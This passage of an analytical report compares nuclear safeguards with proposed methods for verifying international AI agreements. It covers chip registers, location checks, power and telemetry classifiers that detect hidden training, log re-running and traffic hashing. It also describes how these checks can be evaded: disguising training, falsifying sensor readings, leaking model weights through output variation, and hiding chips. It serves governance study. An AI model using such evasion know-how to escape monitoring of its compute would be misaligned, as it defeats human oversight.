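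The analysts were not much more accurate about countries with nuclear energy, because they overestimated those programmes far more often (48 per cent compared with 15 per cent). A supplier may prefer false alarms to missed bombs, but a wrongly suspected buyer will object. The analysts could also misjudge how a country would pursue a weapon. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that one would depend on buying a large reactor abroad, while Iraq was turning to secret enrichment. Governments choose which assessments to declassify and may be slow to release their worst failures.

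A country seeking a bomb was more than three times as likely to be under American sanctions in a given year if it had a nuclear energy programme. Such a country also has more to lose, because its reactors may rely on foreign fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Taiwanese officials accepted American demands in 1977 partly because they expected to get half their electricity from reactors that depended on American fuel. Sweden's energy programme was supposed to support a bomb, but its planners found that reactors using enriched American fuel made more financial sense than the kind suited to producing plutonium for bombs. The American fuel came with inspections, and the programme gave Sweden a reason not to build a bomb.

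A supplier's leverage over a buyer has failed when the supplier would not use it or the buyer saw no gain in complying. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. The United States did not sanction France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders thought that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions against them, which were also a response to apartheid.

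### Help and the terms of help

The studies compare countries that had help or reactors with countries that did not, regardless of the terms suppliers set. Canada's loose 1956 agreement with India counts the same as one made after 1978, when suppliers had tightened their rules. If strict terms lowered the risk and loose terms raised it, an average across all agreements could hide both effects.

Treaty membership is the closest measure of a country's promise not to build nuclear weapons. Kroenig found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire them, but members may have joined because they had little interest in the bomb, so his result cannot isolate the effect of the promise. To measure the effect of conditions on nuclear help, a researcher would need to compare similar countries that bought similar technology on different terms, and too few countries have built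 bombs for much of a comparison.

Kroenig's and Miller's findings fit a policy of selling reactors and fuel while withholding enrichment and reprocessing, but they do not show that such a policy would keep buyers far from a bomb. Miller cites data on 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of which had energy programmes. He thinks many of these countries did not go on to build weapons in large part because they feared detection and sanctions, which would mean that the limit depends on someone being prepared to enforce it.

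Fuhrmann and Miller give suppliers opposite advice. Fuhrmann thinks the United States and others should reconsider whether to help civil programmes at all. Miller wants the United States to export more, because exports bring leverage. He would stop demanding that buyers publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing, since they can turn to Russia instead. To keep those technologies from spreading, he would rely on diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. He could not test this advice with his regressions, because they stop in 2000, nine years before the Emirates accepted that demand in full.

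## Telling a forbidden use from a permitted one

A supplier can punish a broken promise only if it finds out about it. How hard that is depends partly on the technology. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors looks much like one that enriches it for bombs. Inspectors can often tell which it is by going inside, but a government may keep them out because of what else they would see.

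### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe treat distinguishability as one of two separate properties of a technology. They judge it by whether the civil and military versions look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether armed forces deploy them in recognisable ways, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are harder to tell apart.

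Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection reveals about things other than compliance. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that nobody is arming them. They would also learn how many unarmed military drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how a valuable commercial battery works. A rival could use this information to choose targets or to help its own companies. The inspected country faces these risks even if it is complying. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear plant learns a good deal about the country's ability to make a bomb but very little about its tanks.

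If the civil and military versions of a technology are hard to tell apart but it has few uses, states can usually admit inspectors. If the technology is widespread but its military version is obvious, they can usually monitor it from outside. When a technology is very widespread and its versions are very hard to tell apart, only close inspection could distinguish them, and no state will accept that. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

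The theory was tested on 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these changed over time and were counted more than once, for a total of 29 cases.

| Civil and military uses | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements in both cases |
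| Hard to tell apart | Few | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology before 1953 | Agreements in these three, with close inspection or a ban on visible use only |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, which states checked with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Many | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with no verification |

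The most persuasive evidence comes from missiles and space rockets, which became easier to tell apart while the two main rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were going into underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. American satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that said the two were easier to tell apart because the rockets differed.

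Satellites became harder to classify over the same years. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The same governments signed missile treaties in June 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone cannot explain the failures. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much. It was also pursuing missile defences in space, so it had its own reasons to call a ban unworkable.

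### Where nuclear technology and AI fit

In Vaynman and Volpe's classification, the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is niche. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces. They also thought that letting Moscow check that they were not building a bomb would give it less reason to attack.

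They expect AI to have both problems. Its purpose is hidden in code, and armed forces and companies are building it into so many other systems that inspecting it would expose those systems too. They conclude that limits on military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that governments regulate behaviour whose effects other governments can see. But those governments would learn of a violation only after the harm was done.

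This conclusion is stronger than the data support. The dead zone contains only five cases, including motor vehicles, which few governments can ever have wanted to limit by treaty. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 also have identical scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and there are few military uses as weapons but many civilian uses. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone, based on whose objections mattered more in the negotiations. Chemical companies, already used to government inspectors, came to accept international ones, while biotechnology companies kept resisting. This account may be accurate, but it uses the negotiations to classify a technology when the classification is supposed to explain the negotiations. If chemical technology were also in the dead zone, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a serious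 counterexample, because it has some of the most intrusive inspections of any treaty.

Chips and high-performance computers have dead-zone scores in the online appendix but are not among the 24 technologies because they are not weapons. According to the appendix, states have also not seriously considered agreements to limit them. This claim is odd because the appendix elsewhere counts export-control groups as a form of arms control, and one of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers powerful computers. A member of an export-control group breaks its rules by selling, whatever the buyer does afterwards, so the theory is a much stronger argument against use limits than against spread limits.

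How hard it is to tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one also depends on the rule. Under an outright ban on enrichment, nobody has to work out what a centrifuge plant is for. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that, for AI, the difficulty also varies with the stage of development. He thinks that, of the inputs to a model, computing power offers the best chance of telling uses apart, although the same computers can be used to model the climate or plan a war.

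Vaynman and Volpe claim only that these properties matter if all else is equal, which it seldom is. A technology spreads through an army because it is useful, and governments dislike giving up useful technology whether or not it can be inspected. Some treaties may therefore be missing more because the technology was valuable than because states feared spies. States tolerated inspection of nuclear plants partly because the plants were isolated, but also because the superpowers pressed other states to accept checks that the superpowers themselves did not have to accept.

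### Counting nuclear material

Each non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. The agency's inspectors then compare each plant with its design drawings, weigh and sample the material, and check the results against the operator's books. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened or moved a container.

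Under the rules, inspectors can avoid much of the work of judging intentions. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion in these states as removing material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to show that it went into a bomb, because the state's promise of peaceful use in practice requires it to account for its material.

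A country could also cheat without diverting any of the material it had declared. The glossary gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, leaves it there until some has turned into plutonium, and takes it out. The records of declared material would still match what was in the plant, so inspectors have to watch what a plant does as well as count what it holds.

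In India, Israel and Pakistan, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only specified items, and in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states it chooses from a list of plants that the government offers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found the items it checked in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use. That finding covers only those items, so it is compatible with all three countries having nuclear weapons.

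The agency decides how often to inspect using a "significant quantity" of each material and an estimate of how long a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to convert it | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to three weeks | One month |
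| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). People often mistake it for the least that a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore notes that its members already underfund it. The threshold therefore depends on government funding as well as physics.

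### Ten bombs' worth of uncertainty

Accounting works well for whole fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, but less well where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors measure what enters, what leaves and what remains inside. If their measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty over the year is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

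Suppose 80 kg is one standard deviation of the measurement error, and inspectors set their alarm so that an honest operator would trigger it in one year out of twenty. An operator who removed 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing only if the operator removed roughly 260 kg, which is enough for more than thirty bombs. Inspectors could make the alarm more sensitive, but honest operators would then face more accusations.

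More frequent accounting helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the same plant handles about 670 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. With the alarm again set at one in twenty, which means a false alarm about once every 20 months, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg within the month. An operator who took the 8 kg a little at a time would still be very hard to catch. Errors can also accumulate, because an instrument that reads slightly low in January will probably do so in February.

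Inspectors therefore also try to make it hard to remove plutonium unseen. They check the pipework during construction, put sensors on the tanks, and place cameras and radiation detectors at the exits. An operator would have to defeat several of these systems at once. The systems can give inspectors good reason to believe that nobody took any plutonium, but they do not make the measurements more exact. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recommends forbidding commercial reprocessing and large centrifuge plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances against significant diversion. That would replace a limit on the purpose of these activities with a limit on the activities themselves, where accounting is weakest.

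### Looking for what nobody declared

Inspectors can account for all the nuclear material at a state's declared plants and still miss a secret one, as Iraq's undeclared programme had shown by 1991. In 1993 the agency began developing ways to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium further than the government declared.

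By about 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 states, according to the IAEA. Inspectors still need to know where to look, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. He finds that full inspections repeatedly missed undeclared plants without the protocol but have had no known major failure with it. The record with the protocol is encouraging but short. It includes few known attempts to cheat, and successful cheating would not appear in it. A government with something to hide can also decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

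The isolation of nuclear plants no longer offers protection once a military base comes under suspicion. In 2012, the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, where it suspected that Iran had carried out explosives tests related to a nuclear bomb. Iran kept the agency's inspectors out until 2015 and maintained that the site was purely conventional.

### Fuel for submarines

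The inspection rules have an exception for some military uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors. Under paragraph 14 of the standard agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection while the material is in a permitted military use. According to the IAEA's glossary, the state must promise not to use the material in a bomb and must arrange with the agency when inspections will stop and resume.

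No country had used this exception when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. The partners planned to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and inspection of the fuel became a focus of attention that year, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and each reactor contains enough for several bombs.

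The exception fits Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because the rules allow inspectors to withdraw where nuclear technology is no longer isolated from military secrets. An inspector at a power station learns little about a country's other forces, but an inspector inside a submarine could learn how quiet it is and how long it can stay at sea.

Australia has said it will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and will not enrich or reprocess uranium. The agency could therefore check that each unit arrives and eventually leaves intact, without seeing inside. A country that enriched its own submarine fuel could invoke the same paragraph as Australia, but it would be much harder to check, because many people would handle its fuel outside inspection and it would already have the plants to make more.

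### Whether discovery comes in time

A limit works only if discovering a violation and responding to it take less time in total than the breakout time. If inspectors need one month and governments need six more to agree on sanctions that hurt, the breakout time must be longer than seven months.

The IAEA's detection goals for separated plutonium leave governments no time to respond to a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's guidance that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the time needed to convert the material for use in a bomb. The estimates of conversion time assume a country that has secretly prepared everything else, including the other parts of the bomb, so a less prepared country would take longer. Even so, no inspection schedule can give governments six months' warning if the material could be made into a weapon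 in three weeks.

Limiting what a country holds can give other governments more time to respond to a forbidden use. American officials said the 2015 nuclear agreement would lengthen the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The inspectors were there to make sure other governments would know if Iran started.

A supplier should also ask where each side would stand if the agreement collapsed. Under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in the country under inspection. When the agreement broke down, North Korea reprocessed the rods within months. If they had been sent abroad early on, it would have had less to start from after eight years of compliance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run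 only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

### How much doubt is tolerable

No inspection system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, but Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology.

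Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If five of the 50 were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be about 28 and 55 per cent. Better instruments would reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but an American president would still have to judge whether a 55 per cent chance of exposure was enough to deter Moscow, and a Soviet leader would still have to decide how many foreign inspectors were too many.

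The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of a nuclear test ban treaty. In August 1963 they signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the other from outside its borders. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests could always find a remaining doubt, such as the possibility that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its success depended on the rock, the digging and whether other signs gave the test away. Opponents emphasised the conditions that most favoured a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

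Daley describes how such an argument can reinforce itself. A government that fears spies restricts access, the restriction leaves more doubt, and its opponents cite that doubt to demand even closer inspection. He suggests holding joint technical trials before negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, and the treaty that followed in 1996 has a network of about 300 monitoring stations. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents argued that very small tests could still escape detection.

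## Checking what AI chips are used for

Inspectors checking an agreement on AI would have to confirm a data centre owner's account of its computations. They would also have to check that the owner had left nothing out, either by misdescribing work at a known site or by keeping chips at a secret one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem this way for rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. They outline a plausible method for each part, but expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers have built them and tried hard to break them.

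### Where the chips are

The simplest way to find out where chips are is to send inspectors to data centres to count them and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors. They would rather track chips than search for data centres, because a secret building may be hard to find, whereas only a few companies make the chips.

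A chip register would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors could check it by sampling. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. However, sampling from the register would not detect chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, so a register that began now would have to add millions of chips that had already been shipped.

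Several servers could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies, as MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart describes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 kilometres of cable away. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that no other machine answered in its place. MIRI warns that a well-funded attacker could extract this key from current chips and fake the location.

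Inspectors can use a timed reply to estimate a chip's location but not to learn what it is computing, so honest owners have fairly little to fear from it. The American chip industry's association still opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks, and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, equal to perhaps a fifteenth of the number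 of H100 chips Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which was not yet law at that point, would let officials learn where a chip was but not switch it off. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, also mentions a one-year government study of further measures, including ways to verify what a chip is running.

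### Whether the chips are training a large model

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can look for signs of a large training run. Chips that train a model together must exchange corrections to it at every step, while those that only answer questions in text send out much less data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it.

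Suppose several groups of 128 chips were used to train a model with 100 billion weights, each stored as two bytes. In a simple design, the groups would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. Over a link that carries 100 megabits a second, this would take almost four and a half hours, and a training run needs thousands of steps. If the chips were used to answer questions instead, and each produced 2,000 word fragments a second, a group would send only about one megabyte of plain text a second, which the same link could easily carry.

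Scher and Thiergart think suppliers could build such limits with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep monitoring them, but would not need to see any code. An owner who made a false declaration would find it hard to act on, because the groups of chips could not train together efficiently. But engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and each improvement weakens the limits.

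A single group of 128 H100 chips could by itself reach MIRI's proposed training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months, if each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough but reasonable figure. To enforce that ceiling, inspectors would need smaller groups or a way to check how long each group trained. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would let them restrict links, chip speed and numerical precision. If the checks still didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to power off the chips.

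Inspectors could also try to recognise training from its physical effects. Training a model involves producing an output, calculating how each weight contributed to the error, and then adjusting the weights. Inference involves only the first step. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, and the third causes a short dip in power use because the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory.

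Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these signs with sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Once a second, the sensors report measurements such as power, temperature and memory use, without exposing the model or its data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took 10 million readings a second. Both teams trained a classifier on recordings of known work, then tried to fool it by disguising training as something else.

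| | Built-in sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | External power probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models | One H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised, five seconds each |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% at telling training from other work | 97% at telling apart training, inference and non-AI work, without disguises |
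| Hardest disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Who controls the readings | The chip's operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | The inspector |

These are good results for instruments that reveal so little, but inspectors could not rely on them alone. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that was not training. At that rate, a data centre running 10,000 such jobs would produce around 300 false alarms, so an alarm is better treated as a reason to look more closely than as proof. More readings would not necessarily catch the training it missed, because a disguise that fools the classifier once will probably fool it again.

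Disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so a run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A state with plenty of chips might accept the delay. It might also find it easier to falsify the readings from built-in sensors, because the operator's own software reports them. An external probe avoids this weakness, but someone has to install and guard it.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers what an inspector could learn without trusting either the chip or its host computer. The method infers how heavily a chip is working from the timing of its computations and the behaviour of its memory. This would help to reveal that a chip declared idle by its owner was in use, but working out what a busy chip is doing is harder.

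### Whether the log is true

Inspectors could get stronger evidence by having the owner log its work and then rerunning part of it themselves. The owner would divide each job into segments and record the code, data and results for each one. As it made each record, it would give the inspectors only a hash, a short string computed from the record that would no longer match if the record were altered. Later, the inspectors would choose some segments at random, and the owner would have to produce records that matched the hashes. The inspectors would then run those segments again and compare the results.

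The order of these steps matters. If the owner knew in advance which segments the inspectors would choose, it could falsify the others. Without the hashes, it could rewrite a record after the inspectors had chosen it.

If the inspectors re-run 1 per cent of the segments and 500 segments are false, the chance that they miss any particular false one is 0.99. The chance that they miss all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so they have about a 99.3 per cent chance of checking at least one.

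| False segments | 0.1% re-run | 1% re-run | 5% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false record. If a re-run exposed one only half the time, the 99.3 per cent would fall to about 92 per cent. Identical computations can give slightly different results on AI chips, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. Baker and colleagues also warn that an owner might invent records that pass a partial re-run, and think inspectors would need further tests to catch them.

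A large training run would be very hard to hide from this kind of sampling. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁴ operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. If each segment covers one hour of work by an eight-chip server, the owner would have to falsify about 87,000 segments. Inspectors who re-ran one segment in 10,000 would almost certainly pick at least one of the false ones.

An owner could also cheat by overstating how long a real job took. It might report ten hours for a job that took six, and use the other four for something else. Re-running the job would reproduce its results, so inspectors would have to notice that it finished too quickly. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, inspectors would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of it.

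Re-running a computation to check a record requires computers that both sides trust. The owner fears that inspectors will steal its model, and the inspectors fear that the owner will rig the test. One solution is a small, jointly guarded data centre, where the inspectors supply and run the machines while the owner controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors could then learn whether the record matched the re-run without seeing the model. Nobody has built such a data centre for rival states.

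### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same idea to all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the cables would compute hashes of the traffic and send them to the inspectors, while the owner kept the traffic itself. An optical splitter would give the owner a copy of whatever the inspectors received, so the owner could confirm that it contained only hashes. Each side could watch the other's equipment, and neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

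Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

The design has not been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design's one large gap is that an owner could hide information in the slight variation between a model's possible answers. In the worst case, they calculate, a cluster of 200,000 processors could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers have done this on their own systems.

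The device would also do little about a forbidden computation whose results stayed in the building or left it only as a few words. For that, inspectors would need to monitor the connections between the chips, but much of the equipment that connects them is proprietary or packaged with the chips.

All the checks on logs and traffic share two limits. They can expose false records from declared chips, but a chip in a secret building produces no record to sample. They also cannot expose a forbidden purpose behind a true record. For example, a log might show that a customer asked a chemistry model to rank 10,000 molecules by toxicity. Inspectors could re-run the request and get exactly the same ranking, but they still would not know whether the customer wanted to avoid the most toxic molecules or make them.

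### Which model ran

Some agreements would depend on knowing which model a company was running. If two governments agreed that companies could release only models that had passed certain tests, a company might test a harmless model and release another. Inspectors could catch this by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use. They could also re-run a sample of prompts on the tested model and compare the answers, since a different model would usually give different ones.

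Inspectors might use confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, to get a hash they could trust. The two sides agree on a program, and the chip runs it on the owner's weights and the inspectors' test questions without revealing either side's data to the other. The chip releases only the result, with a digital signature showing which program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined.

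When rival states check each other's chip use, the weak point is the security of the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also want separate monitoring devices, which suppliers could design for security and attach to existing chips.

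A chip could also be designed to run only what its licence covers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would check the licence and count down an allowance of computation. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors in total. If they resisted tampering, a smuggled chip would stop working when its allowance ran out, so the blocks could help even with chips that inspectors never found. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips should verify a licence before going online.

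Whoever issues the licences could also use them to shut down a rival's hospitals or armed forces. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the chips' owner issue its own licences while inspectors watch. Under the second arrangement, inspectors could not enforce limits but would still see which chips were active.

Knowing which model a chip ran does not show what that model can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments might check compliance with a ban on research that advances AI, considers locking chips so that they run only approved models. A list of approved models seems safer than a list of banned ones, because testers cannot reliably rule out dangerous abilities in an unfamiliar model. The nearest precedent, the technology publishers use to stop people copying films and software, has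 a poor record.

### What the answers were for

Someone or something has to read an answer to judge its purpose. Scher suggests running classifiers on every prompt and answer to look for forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen their customers' requests for other kinds of misuse, so adding a category would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covered every request would be much harder, and a customer could word a forbidden request to look innocent.

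When forbidden requests are rare, even a good classifier would flag far more innocent requests than forbidden ones. Suppose customers send a billion requests, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that caught 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flagged one innocent request in a thousand would find 99 of the 100, but it would also raise about a million false alarms. Someone would have to examine all the flagged requests, which might include medical questions, company plans and military work. This is the problem of integration again, and it is why governments might accept power meters in a data centre but not classifiers that report to a foreign body.

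The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that power and network meters added to existing chips cannot show what is being computed. The meters can help enforce a limit on the amount of computation, but not on what people discuss with an AI. Reading the conversations would help only partly, because people don't have to say why they are asking.

A ban on training runs above a set size is easier to check than a ban on harmful uses. Such a run takes many chip-hours, which gives inspectors thousands of chances to notice it, and they do not need to know what the model is for. A harmful answer may take one server a few seconds and resemble millions of harmless ones. If inspectors re-ran 1 per cent of all requests, they would miss a single forbidden request 99 times out of 100, and might not recognise it if they did pick it.

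Scher's study includes a way to answer some questions about purpose by inspecting training runs. A covert team might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method, and large clusters would be under inspection. Reviewers, probably using automated tools, could check the code of every large run for previously unknown methods, without needing to know who had invented them or why. But this would not stop a team that also had enough hidden chips for the final run.

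### Smaller training runs and more inference

The advantage of limiting training will shrink if developers can train equally capable models with less computation. At the rate of improvement the MIRI team cites, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take far fewer than the ceiling allows within two years. Governments could lower the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to watch more sites and look for signs of training that are harder to detect.

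Experiments to develop better methods use even less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations per innovation. Hiding that many operations in the earlier example would take only about 87 falsified segments, and inspectors who re-ran 1 per cent of all segments would have a 58 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. They would have no chance if the eight chips were in an undeclared office. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

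Training can also be hard to distinguish from inference. In some training now, the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it according to which attempts succeeded. For most of such a run, the chips perform inference, just as they would for a customer. An agreement would have to specify whether those attempts count as training, and inspectors would have to link them to the adjustments, which might happen on other machines.

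More inference also requires more chips, which increases the absolute error in any measurement of their use. If inspectors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s only to within 5 per cent, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate sizeable errors. They think early agreements would probably be of this kind, made before a small amount of computing power can do serious harm.

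Inference itself could become the forbidden activity. Until now, a secret AI project has needed both chips and expert researchers, who can leak or defect. Scher argues that if AI systems learn to do the research, a secret project would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore also considers ways to prevent the development and spread of models that can automate AI research.

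### How soon inspectors could have these tools

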